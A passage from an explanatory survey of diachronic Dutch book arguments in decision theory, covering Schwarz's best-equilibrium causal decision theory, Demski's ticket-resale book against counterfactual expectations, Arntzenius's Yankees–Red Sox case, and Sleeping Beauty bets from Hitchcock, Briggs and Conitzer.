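| Decided not to press | about 0 | +$0.50 | pressing: −$0.50 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | $0 | either act: −$0.50 |

While she is undecided, she has an even chance of ending up on either side and trusts that the predictor foresaw which, so she thinks she is equally likely to lose or win $0.50.

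In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes two versions of causal decision theory. The permissive version allows every ratifiable option. The best-equilibrium version, which Schwarz prefers, allows only the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility, supposing that the agent chooses it. A player who follows the permissive version may press the button, but one who follows the best-equilibrium version leaves it alone and bets, whatever her initial credence, so she never takes the losing path.

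Neal uses a similar rule for Newcomb Insurance with a predictor who simulates the player's thoughts. If the transparent box holds $40, he finds two stable equilibria, worth $125 and $99.50, and favours the one worth more. In that equilibrium, the player takes one box and bets "right", as an evidential decision theorist would.

Letting q move is not enough to protect the player. At q = 0.7, pressing looks $0.40 better than not pressing, so she leans towards pressing, which raises q and makes pressing look better still. If she deliberates in small steps, like Armendt's man in Damascus, she ends up pressing. Without the bet, her credence would return to one half, because she would want to do the opposite of whatever the predictor expected. The bet reverses this by making a correct prediction worth $2 more to her than a wrong one.

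She therefore has to compare the possible stopping points before she drifts into one, using what she would expect on learning that she had chosen each option. This is a conditional expectation, so the best-equilibrium theory ranks ratifiable options the same way evidential decision theory does. Schwarz makes this point when he writes that a better equilibrium is better because "it carries better news about your options". The theory still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing is not ratifiable and is excluded before the comparison. But in Psycho Insurance, the causal decision theorist avoids the loss by using conditional expectations, which she is supposed to ignore in Newcomb's problem.

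### Would she still trust the predictor?

Schwarz also doubts that pressing is a real equilibrium. It looks stable because the player thinks that if she left the button alone, she would still bet and would lose $1.50, but it is not clear that she would still bet.

Schwarz compares her to a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem who is sure that the opaque box is empty. He asks whether, if she had taken only that box, she would have expected to find a million dollars in it or would have knowingly taken an empty box. He thinks the second answer is defensible. He imagines that she enjoys discovering her own mistakes and values such a discovery at $2,000. If she would have expected the million, one-boxing would have given her a surprise worth $2,000, which is more than the $1,000 she gets from two-boxing, so two-boxing would no longer be rational.

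If the second answer is right, a player who is sure she will press should think that if she left the button alone, she would consider the prediction wrong and decline the bet. She would then get $0, which is better than −$0.50, so pressing is not ratifiable and even the permissive theory rules it out.

This answer is hard to combine with conditionalization. Before choosing, the player has a low credence that the predictor expected her to press, given that she doesn't press. If she didn't press and conditionalized on that, she would trust the prediction and take the bet. To decline it, she would have to abandon her earlier conditional credences. Schwarz says only that the matter isn't obvious. He links it to a general difficulty with reasoning backwards through a series of choices, which is that an agent may not think the same way after a move she considers irrational.

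### Changing plans without losing money

The best-equilibrium theory is not dynamically consistent, even though it avoids the loss in Psycho Insurance. Schwarz shows this with a version of Newcomb Insurance in which the player may toss a coin to choose between one box and two. The predictor can't foresee how the coin will land but is otherwise infallible. If the player could settle both steps in advance, the only ratifiable plan would be to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. If she makes the choices one at a time, under the best-equilibrium theory she should take one box and bet "right", which pays $125.

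So the player does $50 better by departing from the only plan she could have chosen in advance, and a binding commitment to that plan would leave her worse off. Schwarz explains that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty half the time for someone who plans to toss the coin, but always fills it for someone who intends to one-box.

The permissive theory lets her carry out the coin plan. Schwarz proves that, outside some unusual cases, if this theory allows a plan in advance, it also allows her to follow it step by step. Yet this is the version that may lead her to accept the certain loss in Psycho Insurance, unless Schwarz's doubt about that equilibrium is correct. In this case, then, the more consistent version is more exposed to a Dutch book. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that inconsistency is hard to avoid, because under the assumptions behind these complaints,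 a similar problem arises in every decision theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates.

### The box offer again

The best-equilibrium theory works in Psycho Insurance because one of the ratifiable options is good. In the box offer, where each $1 box holds $3 unless the seller expected the buyer to take it, no option is ratifiable. Suppose again that the seller is right 75% of the time whatever the buyer does, and that her errors split evenly between the other two predictions.

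| What the buyer has decided | Causal value of buying B1 | Causal value of buying B2 | Causal value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | +$1.625 | $0 |
| Buy B2 | +$1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Refuse | +$1.625 | +$1.625 | $0 |

If he has settled on B1, for example, B2 has a 0.875 chance of holding the prize and is worth 3 × 0.875 − 1 = $1.625. Whatever he settles on, some other option looks better, so the theory has no ratifiable choice to select.

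He might instead stay undecided between the boxes, giving each an even chance. The probability that the seller expected him to buy B1 is then 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.4375, and the same holds for B2. Buying either box therefore appears to be worth 3 × 0.5625 − 1 ≈ $0.69. A buyer who deliberates in small steps can stop here, because the boxes look equally good and both look better than refusing. But he will eventually buy one of them, and if the seller is 75% accurate about which, he loses $0.25 on average. Schwarz does not count this as an equilibrium, because the undecided state is worth less than either purchase appears to be.

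In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the boxes using the credences the buyer has before deliberating. Using the buyer's final credences doesn't remove the problem, since the causal case for buying a box holds whatever those credences are.

Schwarz's answer depends on what the seller can foresee. If she can't tell how an undecided buyer will end up choosing, the buyer gains money on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20 to cancel the sale. Like tossing a coin, this avoids the problem by giving up the assumption that she is 75% accurate about his purchase. If she can foresee his final choice, Schwarz says that refusing still seems better than buying, though he could understand someone who held that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. Causal decision theory doesn't recommend the purchase on either view. But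 if it forbids none of the options, the buyer may still make the purchase. And if refusing is better, the reason can't be its counterfactual expectation, which is never the highest of the three options. Refusing does have the highest conditional expectation.

*Escaping the cycle* (Gallow 2022) gives a case that is harder for the best-equilibrium theory, because the case does have a ratifiable option and that option loses money. A player takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. An infallible predictor has put nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a bill for $100 in the one before it. Suppose she takes A. If the predictor expected her to keep it, A is empty and B holds $100. If the predictor expected her to swap, A holds the bill and B is empty. After the $60 fee, swapping looks $40 better in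 both cases, so it is the only ratifiable choice. She pays $60 for an empty box, while an evidential decision theorist keeps the first box and breaks even.

Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, since the predictor puts a bill in the first box if the player will swap and leaves it empty otherwise. He still finds the swap odd, because the player pays $60 for a box she could have taken for free at the start.

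## A bet bought before the choice and sold back during it

Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller and Ahmed's bookie both needed a specially designed game. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a bookie can make a sure profit in almost any Newcomb-like problem by adding two side deals. The bookie only needs an act that the agent might perform and whose counterfactual expectation differs from its conditional expectation.

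Demski sketched the idea in 2019 in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, asked readers in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* how far it could be generalized, and published a more careful version in 2020. His target is wider than causal decision theory. It includes every counterfactual-based theory, meaning any theory that ranks acts by counterfactual expectations, whether the counterfactuals are physical or logical. (A logical counterfactual concerns, for example, what would follow if a computation gave a different answer.)

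Just before the agent chooses, the bookie offers a ticket B on some act a. If the counterfactual expectation of a is higher than the conditional one, the ticket has these terms:

B pays E(U | do(a)) − U if the agent does a, and nothing otherwise.

If the counterfactual expectation is the lower of the two, the ticket pays U − E(U | do(a)) instead. A negative payment means the agent owes the bookie. Unlike in the barometer bets, the bookie doesn't refund the price if the agent does something else.

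At this point the agent is forecasting its act, as the box buyer did on Monday, so it uses its ordinary probabilities. If it does a, it expects utility E(U | a), so the ticket is worth:

Value of B in advance = P(a) × |E(U | do(a)) − E(U | a)|

The bookie sells the agent the ticket for 2d, which is below this value. As part of the choice itself, the bookie then offers to buy the ticket back for d. Each act now comes with or without the sale, and the agent ranks all these options by counterfactual expectation. The ticket's expected payoff would be E(U | do(a)) − E(U | do(a)) = 0 if the agent were to do a, and the ticket would pay nothing if it were to do anything else. Selling therefore looks better by d whichever act it chooses, so the agent sells. It has paid 2d, received d and given up the ticket, so it has lost d whatever happens next.

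### A ticket for the man in Damascus

Once his deliberation settles, the man in Death in Damascus gives each city a probability of 0.5. His counterfactual expectation for riding to Aleppo is then 5, but his conditional expectation is 0 because the appointment book is never wrong. Suppose he wants any winnings to go to his family, so the money counts in full even if he dies.

The bookie's ticket pays him 5 if he goes to Aleppo and dies, and costs him 5 if he goes there and survives. In advance it is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to him. With d = 1, the price is 2, so he buys it for an apparent gain of 0.5. When he chooses, he holds the book's entry fixed and gives himself an even chance of surviving in Aleppo. The ticket then looks worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0, and he sells it for 1. The side deals have these results:

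| | Book says Aleppo | Book says Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo, keep the ticket | +3 | −7 |
| Go to Aleppo, sell the ticket | −1 | −1 |
| Stay in Damascus, keep the ticket | −2 | −2 |
| Stay in Damascus, sell the ticket | −1 | −1 |

The −7 can't happen with a perfect book, since the man goes to Aleppo only if Aleppo is written in it. But the causal formula gives the two columns equal weight, so keeping the ticket and riding to Aleppo has a calculated value of −2. An evidential decision theorist with the same ticket would keep it, ride to Aleppo and leave his family 3 units better off.

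The man's best option still includes selling the ticket, even if his credences start moving again while he decides and the ticket no longer looks worthless. If he becomes 80% sure that he will go to Aleppo, the ticket looks worth 3 if he goes there, more than the bookie is offering. But riding to Aleppo with the ticket is then worth 2 + 3 = 5, while staying in Damascus and selling is worth 8 + 1 = 9. Riding to Aleppo with the ticket is always worth exactly 5, because the ticket makes up any difference between what he gets and 5. One of the two cities is always worth at least 5 without the ticket, and selling adds 1, so he can always get at least 6 by selling.

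### Seeing the resale coming

Someone who knows they will sell the ticket back has a good reason not to buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer ran into the same problem when they considered letting the box buyer return his purchase for a fee.

Demski's 2019 sketch gets round this. The man makes a side bet as part of his choice, paying 1 for a ticket that pays 3 if he survives. By the causal formula, the bet gains him 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Right afterwards, the bookie offers him 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He now knows which city he chose and expects to die there, so he accepts and ends up 0.5 worse off. The bookie makes the second offer whether or not the man took the first bet. Refusing the first bet therefore wouldn't stop him from accepting the second offer, so the first bet still looks worth making.

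The same device works in the revised version. Suppose the bookie will pay the man 1 for a ticket during the choice even if he doesn't own one and has to write it himself. By the causal formula this looks like free money, so he will do it. But beforehand he expects a ticket he writes to cost him 2.5, for a net loss of 1.5. If he buys one first and sells it back, he loses only 1. So he buys, knowing that he will lose 1 and could have kept his money by refusing both deals. The box buyer who pays $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's sale is in the same position.

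### Keeping the bets small

Because a bet on one's own act can be a reason to perform it, the side deals may change what the agent does and so remove the gap the bookie is trying to exploit.

Alex Appel raised this worry about the 2019 sketch with an example. An agent slightly prefers a left path, worth 0, to a right path, worth −10. It hardly ever goes right unless a cosmic ray has scrambled its decision, in which case it loses another 1,000. Its counterfactual expectation for going right is about −10, but its conditional expectation is about −1,010. To exploit this gap as the sketch suggests, the bookie would have to offer a bet that made the right path attractive. Going right would then be a sensible choice, so it would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray.

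Demski answered by moving the first bet to before the choice and shrinking the stakes. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million, and a ray sends the agent right. Before choosing, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 units if it goes right and a ray has struck. While choosing, it sells the ticket for a tenth of what it paid, because it means to go left. It has lost the other nine tenths, and the bets were too small to affect which way it went.

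The bookie can shrink the ticket in Damascus too. If he multiplies every amount by 0.001, the man buys the ticket for 0.002 and sells it for 0.001, so he still loses 0.001 for certain. Demski notes that a bet this small shouldn't change an agent's behaviour unless two acts are exactly tied. The two cities are tied at the man's resting point, so small stakes alone don't rule out a change there. But the bet preserves the tie, because the man sells the ticket wherever he goes and the resale price adds the same amount to both cities.

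Buying the ticket must not change the act's probability either. If the purchase made the man less than 40% likely to go to Aleppo, the full-sized ticket would be worth less than its price of 2. One reader suggested that an agent's probabilities would shift after the purchase until it no longer wanted to sell, in which case the argument would only limit how far the two expectations can differ. Demski replies that Dutch book arguments normally make the same assumption. Nobody asks whether accepting a bet against rain makes rain more likely, and people can bet on an election in which they also vote. He thinks an opponent would need a rule forbidding such situations, and he doesn't see a sensible one.

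Demski admits that this isn't completely convincing, since acts under an agent's control might obey different laws of probability. To make that seem less plausible, he borrows the idea of an imp who sits on the agent's shoulder and predicts what it will do without influencing it. The usual betting arguments apply to the imp's probabilities, so it would be odd if they didn't apply to the agent's. But another reader pointed out that the imp never makes the choice and so never sells the ticket back, and Demski accepted the point. The imp example therefore supports only the first half of the argument, in which the agent prices the ticket.

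### What the bookie knows and what the agent learns

A bookie who profits from inside information hasn't shown that anyone is irrational. Demski's bookie needs the two expectations and the probability of the act, which the agent also knows. He doesn't need to predict the act, because he profits whichever one the agent chooses. Rescorla complained that the bookie in van Fraassen's book has to know the agent's later credences, but Demski's doesn't, because he makes the resale offer in every case. His numbers can also be slightly off. If he writes the Damascus ticket with 5.5 instead of 5, it looks worth 0.5 during the choice, and the man still sells it for 1.

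Alex Mennen, commenting on the revised argument, pointed out that an agent may be unsure of its act only because it expects new information before it has to choose. For example, an investor will buy a share tomorrow if the morning's report is good, which has probability one half. Buying gains 10 after a good report and loses 10 after a bad one. This evening, the counterfactual expectation of buying is 0, but the conditional expectation is 10, because the investor will buy only after good news. The bookie charges 4 for a ticket that pays whatever the investor makes on the share, and offers to buy it back for 2 in the morning. If the report is good, the investor keeps a ticket worth 10. If it is bad, they sell the ticket back. The investor gains 6 or loses 2 on the ticket, an average gain of 2.

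A gap between the two expectations is harmless if it closes before the choice. Demski's argument requires a gap that remains when the agent chooses and has nothing left to learn, so he places the first deal immediately before the decision.

Some critics reply that the man in Damascus does learn which city he is going to. Demski denies this, because the man evaluates each option, riding to Aleppo or staying, by supposing that he takes it. Demski adds that learning wouldn't excuse the loss anyway. It can be reasonable to buy a ticket and sell it at a discount after bad news, but someone who is bound to want to sell whatever the news should not have bought the ticket.

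### Forced exploration

If an act has probability zero, the ticket on it is worth nothing in advance, so the agent won't buy it. The expectation conditional on the act is also undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. This is common in theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every act the agent won't take.

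One way to rule this out is forced exploration, where an agent takes every act with at least a small probability ε, however bad the act looks. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, an earlier argument that the two expectations coincide, imposes this rule directly. Demski came to prefer a weaker rule, where an agent refuses any act it can prove it will take. If its logic is sound, such an agent can never prove what it will do, and it shouldn't give probability zero to something it hasn't refuted. He also mentions the idea that agents should feel free to take any of the acts they are choosing between. He presents all this as speculation about how widely the argument applies.

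Mennen objects that forced exploration gives the bookie the wrong kind of probability. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem intends to take both boxes but has a 1% chance of taking only the opaque box by accident, and the predictor is 95% accurate even about accidents. The opaque box contains the million with probability 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059. The counterfactual expectation of one-boxing is $59,000, and the conditional expectation is $950,000. A ticket on one-boxing is worth 0.01 × ($950,000 − $59,000) = $8,910 in advance, so the bookie can sell it for $8,000 and offer to buy it back for $4,000 during the choice.

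The agent decides to take both boxes and sell. In 99 cases out of 100 it does so, giving up a ticket that is already worthless, and loses $4,000. In the remaining case it slips, takes one box and still holds the ticket, which is worth $891,000 on average. Overall it comes out about $4,870 ahead.

Demski accepts that this agent escapes but answers that its decision theory still gives bad advice. A decision theory is supposed to apply to all agents, including those that don't always follow it. For an agent that one-boxes, causal decision theory ranks selling the ticket ($63,000 in total) above keeping it ($59,000), so it recommends giving up a ticket worth $891,000 for $4,000. An agent that followed this advice would lose $4,000 whichever boxes it took. Demski adds that causal decision theorists can hardly object to this kind of test, because they criticize evidential decision theory for its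 advice in the smoking case, even though it is hard to see how a committed follower of either theory could end up there.

But Mennen also considers an agent that can decide in advance what to do with the ticket if it accidentally takes only one box. The agent forecasts this slip rather than choosing it, so even a causal decision theorist can use the expectation conditional on it. The ticket is worth $891,000 on average if the agent slips, so the agent plans to keep it. Demski's criticism therefore works only if causal decision theory has to treat accidental one-boxing as a choice. A causal decision theorist can reasonably say that the agent chose to take both boxes and took only one by accident.

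The argument is stronger against agents who, like the man in Damascus, are unsure what they will do because they haven't finished working it out. Demski thinks most real agents are like this, since even an agent that follows a fixed procedure may not know the procedure's result before running it.

### When the agent already knows its act

A causal decision theorist might reply that an agent who knows its own reasoning can predict its choice. In Newcomb's problem with a 95% accurate predictor, let q be the probability that the agent will take one box. The gap between the two expectations for one-boxing is $900,000 × (1 − q), so a ticket on it is worth:

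Value of B in advance = $900,000 × q(1 − q)

This is $225,000 for an agent who is completely undecided. It falls to about $0.90 if one-boxing has a probability of one in a million, and to zero if the agent is certain to take both boxes. On the classical view of Dutch books, a sure loss of a few cents is as bad a sign as a large one. Demski suggests that agents with limited computing power might be allowed small losses of this kind, as they are in logical induction. That theory treats beliefs as market prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit without limit. Agents allowed such losses could then keep larger gaps for less likely acts.

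The argument still requires the two expectations of an act to agree when the agent is certain of performing it. A committed two-boxer who believes that the million is there with probability 0.05 meets this requirement, since both expectations of two-boxing are $51,000. They can still believe that one-boxing would have brought only $50,000, because no bookie can sell them a ticket on something they are sure they won't do.

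The man in Damascus can't use this defence, because neither city is ratifiable for him. As Demski points out, a causal decision theorist who insists that agents know their acts has to give up the usual causal account of this case.

Demski also tried to extend the Dutch book to acts with probability zero. Suppose some further rule fills in the missing conditional expectation, so that the committed two-boxer expects $950,000 given that they take one box. The bookie pays them $1 to accept a contract that pays U − $500,000 if they one-box. They accept, since they are sure it will never come into effect. The bookie then offers to cancel the contract for $1,000. A two-boxer ignores the offer and keeps the dollar, so there is no Dutch book. But if they compare only the two ways of one-boxing, the contract is worth −$450,000 by the causal formula, so they would pay to cancel it. Under causal decision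 theory, they therefore prefer one-boxing with a sure loss of $999 on the side deals to one-boxing without it. Demski finds this preference fairly damning, though the two-boxer never loses the money.

Forced exploration can't always supply the missing probability. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, which Demski posted in January 2019, considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A perfect predictor simulates the agent in front of two full boxes, and fills the large one only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. A real agent who sees a full large box therefore never takes both, even by accident, because the predictor would have foreseen the accident. Demski says that thinking about cases like this was a large part of why he moved away from the view that the two expectations always coincide.

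### The two expectations should agree

The Dutch book formalizes Paul Christiano's argument for evidential decision theory, which Demski calls the "simple argument". Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the theory in *EDT vs CDT* (2018). Someone choosing between left and right will either go left and face the results they expect given that they go left, or go right and face the results they expect given that they go right. Either way, they don't expect the results that the causal formula describes, so Christiano sees no particular reason to consider those results when deciding.

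A causal decision theorist can answer that a counterfactual expectation is a tool for comparing acts, not a forecast. The Dutch book challenges this answer, because the man in Damascus prices the ticket by forecasts before the choice and by counterfactual expectations during it, and the bookie collects the difference.

Demski draws a narrower conclusion than Christiano. He thinks the book shows that a rational agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree for any act it might perform. The book doesn't directly establish which of the two should change. But ordinary betting arguments already tie conditional expectations to the agent's probabilities, so in practice the counterfactual expectation has to change. The man in Damascus would have to lower his from 5 to 0 for both cities.

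Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without bets in *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*. He argues that causal and evidential decision theory give the same advice under two conditions. The agent's beliefs must fit the statistical pattern that its causal model implies, and the agent must take account of all the information that goes into its decision. Predictors and identical twins break the first condition if the model contains only physical causes, because the agent's choice is then correlated with things that the model treats as independent of it. A reader added the usual restriction that the result covers only acts with positive probability.

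If the two expectations agree for every available act, both theories rank the acts the same way. Demski nevertheless prefers to keep counterfactuals. They can assign values to acts with probability zero, and they do better in the Troll Bridge problem, where an agent that relies on conditional expectations reasons that it should not cross a safe bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he proposes that counterfactual expectations should match conditional ones in real situations without being calculated from them, but he had not yet worked out a theory that does this. His colleague Sam Eisenstat had favoured a view that accepts almost any counterfactual expectations as long as they are right about the act actually taken. That view allows two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and Demski reports that Eisenstat gave it up after coming to accept the Dutch book argument.

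An agent who follows Demski's rule and is unsure what it will do takes one box in the standard Newcomb's problem, because its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing must be $950,000. But Demski thinks evidential decision theorists should two-box more often than people suppose. If the predictor knows no more about the choice than the agent does, the agent's knowledge already accounts for the correlation, as in the tickle defence. The counterfactual and conditional expectations then both favour taking both boxes, and there is no difference between them for a bookmaker to exploit.

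Demski raised a further doubt about his argument in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. The Dutch book exploits a form of dynamic inconsistency, and both theories are dynamically inconsistent in some problems, so it seems arbitrary to hold one form against causal decision theory. His later answer is that evidential decision theory is consistent whenever payoffs depend only on the acts an agent actually takes, and not on what it would have done in other circumstances. In those problems, the value that a later choice adds to an earlier plan is the probability of reaching that choice multiplied by its expected utility at the time, so the agent has no reason to change its mind. The original Newcomb's problem is one of these, and causal decision theorists still wish beforehand that they could commit to one box. The transparent version is excluded because the contents of the large box depend on what the agent would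 do if it saw that box full.

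## Bets that cost evidential decision theorists money

Two cases suggest that evidential decision theorists can also be led to accept losing bets. In one, a gambler hears a prediction about her own bet. In the other, a woman loses her memory between bets.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, describes Mary, an evidential decision theorist who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games. Before each game, Mary must choose one of two bets:

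| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Without further information, she would bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. Betting on the Red Sox would lose an average of $0.70 a game. But just before she chooses, someone who perfectly predicts both her bets and the games tells her whether she will win or lose her next bet.

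If Mary hears that she will win, she expects $1 from a Yankees bet and $2 from a Red Sox bet. If she hears that she will lose, she expects a $2 loss from a Yankees bet and a $1 loss from a Red Sox bet. The Red Sox bet looks $1 better either way, so she bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of $0.70 a game. A causal decision theorist still gives the Yankees a 90% chance after either announcement, so they bet on the Yankees and gain an average of $0.70 a game.

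Arntzenius uses this example to object to the argument that one-boxers must be rational because they end up richer. In this example, causal decision theorists predictably end up richer.

The causal advice can change, though, depending on which bet the causal decision theorist expects to place. Arntzenius assumes that they have no opinion about this. Suppose instead that they are sure they will bet on the Yankees, and then learn that they will lose the bet. They should conclude that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. Once they are sure they will bet on the Red Sox, the same news implies that the Yankees will win, so they keep changing their mind, like the man in Damascus.

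### Paying not to hear the announcement

Mary can work out beforehand that she should expect to lose $0.70 if she hears the announcement and to gain $0.70 if she doesn't. She would therefore pay up to $1.40 a game for earplugs to protect herself from her own later reasoning. If they cost $1.10, she loses money whatever happens: $0.10 if the Yankees win and $3.10 if they don't. She could have saved the $1.10 by listening to the announcement and backing the Yankees anyway. This isn't quite a Dutch book, because she has to bet on every game and either bet can lose.

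The evidential decision theorist who pays $100,000 not to see inside Newcomb's opaque box has the same problem. Arntzenius traces it to a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. Under this principle, if an agent will change only by conditionalizing on new evidence, the value it gives an act now should equal the average of the values it expects to give that act later.

The causal formula satisfies this principle because it uses unconditional probabilities, and an agent's present probability for a causal hypothesis equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. (The hypotheses must be detailed enough to fix each act's outcome, or at least the chances of each outcome.) The evidential formula uses probabilities conditional on the act, which need not average out this way. Since Mary expects to back the Red Sox, she expects to hear "you will lose" nine times out of ten. She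 values a Yankees bet at +$0.70 now, but after the announcement she will value it, on average, at 0.1 × $1 − 0.9 × $2 = −$1.70.

If the values do average out, an agent can't expect free information to make it worse off. It can learn something first and then choose whichever act looks best, which on average is at least as good as any act it could choose now. A causal decision theorist who expects to keep reasoning the same way therefore has no reason to buy earplugs, provided that hearing the announcement has no other effects. The box buyer who pays $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's sale does so to avoid an offer rather than to avoid learning something.

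David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree but think he chose the wrong example. Lewis relied on Newcomb's problem, where some rival theories also recommend taking one box.

### Ahmed and Price's reply

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argue that the baseball case is subtly incoherent. They draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that they affect the past. The announcements are odd because one of the two bets must win, so Mary can lose whichever she picks only if the result of the game varies with her choice.

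With some gamblers, the predictor could not always make a true announcement. Suppose a gambler will back the Yankees if she hears that she will win, and the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would be false. But this doesn't help Mary. She backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, so the predictor can always tell her the truth.

Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Ahmed's book makes a related point, which Schwarz discusses in *Why ain'cha rich?*. For Ahmed, what is foreseeable depends on what the agent knows when choosing. Among gamblers who have heard that they will win, Red Sox backers get $2 and Yankees backers get $1. Among gamblers who have heard that they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 less than Yankees backers. On this way of counting, evidential decision theorists never do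 foreseeably worse.

Schwarz answers that this amounts to judging decision theories by whether they agree with evidential decision theory. He would compare only people who face the same facts outside their control, such as the same contents in the opaque box. In that comparison, two-boxers get more money. He admits he has no neutral argument for his way of comparing people either.

This seems right about the long-run averages, but Mary's earplugs raise a separate problem. She buys them before she has heard anything, because of her own conditional expectation. Her later bets on the Red Sox are a mistake by the evidential standard she applies when she buys the earplugs.

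### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening. Beauty knows all this, but on waking she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

"Halfers" answer 1/2. Beauty knew that she would wake up at least once, so she seems to learn nothing about the coin by waking up. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. The philosopher Adam Elga gave another argument for 1/3 in 2000. The two tails awakenings are indistinguishable to Beauty, so she should consider them equally likely. If she then learned that it was Monday, she should give heads and tails equal chances, since the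 researchers might not toss the coin until Monday night. She should therefore consider heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday equally likely.

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, defended the thirders with a diachronic Dutch book. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a $15 ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening he sells her a $10 ticket that pays $20 if the coin landed heads. Both prices look fair to someone with a credence of one half, and a small discount would make her want to buy. She loses $5 however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she spends $25 and gets back $20. If it lands tails, she buys the second ticket twice, so she spends $35 and gets back $30.

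The bookie doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't. He can sleep in the same laboratory, take the same drug and offer a ticket whenever they both wake up. Hitchcock contrasts this with a supposed book against thirders, in which the bookie makes his second offer only on Monday. If Beauty knows his rule, she learns from the offer that it is Monday, so she gives heads a probability of one half and refuses.

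But Hitchcock's book works only if Beauty is also a causal decision theorist. An evidential decision theorist treats buying the ticket now as evidence that she buys it at every awakening. She therefore expects to gain $10 if the coin landed heads and to lose $20 if it landed tails. If her credence in heads is one half, the expected value of buying is 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5, so she refuses the ticket.

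Rachael Briggs published a Dutch book against evidential thirders in 2010. Beauty's Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. The bet at each awakening loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An evidential thirder counts the winnings from both tails awakenings, so she values the awakening bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0 and will take it if the bookie adds a few cents. If she takes every bet, she loses about $5 however the coin lands. Her mistake is to count the extra awakening twice, once in her credence and once in the payoff. A causal thirder counts only the present bet's $5, so she values the bet at about −$3.33 and refuses it.

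Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe, as long as Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Write C(w) for the probability of a possible course of events w on Sunday, n(w) for the number of awakenings it contains, and x(w) for what the bet pays each time. Both kinds of Beauty accept a bet when:

Σ C(w) × n(w) × x(w) > 0

The causal thirder gets the factor n(w) from her credences, and the evidential halfer gets it from her payoffs. This sum is also the total that Beauty would expect on Sunday from taking the bet at every awakening. If each bet has a positive expected total, the bets can't add up to a certain loss.

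Arguments about Beauty's credence therefore often depend on a view about decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for her problem. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) has her maximize the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected winnings, and concludes that she should be a thirder.

### White, black and grey rooms

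*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) gives a case in which evidential decision theorists lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and again forgets Monday. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's.

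On Sunday, the bookie sells Beauty a $20 ticket that pays $42 if Tuesday's room will be grey. It has an even chance of paying, so it is worth $21 to her. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. He offers nothing in a grey room. If she buys every ticket, she gets these results:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
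|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sunday ticket | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday ticket | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday ticket | no offer | +$9 | +$9 | no offer |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out the sequence black then grey, and each of the other three sequences contains exactly one white room. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that the three are equally likely, so the ticket has a 2/3 chance of paying. A causal decision theorist values it at 2/3 × $33 = $22 and won't pay $24.

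An evidential decision theorist notices that the colour makes no difference to the offer. If she buys in a white room, she almost certainly buys in a black one too. She therefore expects to win $18 over the two days if Tuesday's room isn't grey, and to lose $24 if it is:

2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4

So she buys the ticket. She reasons the same way in a black room and ends up $2 poorer for certain.

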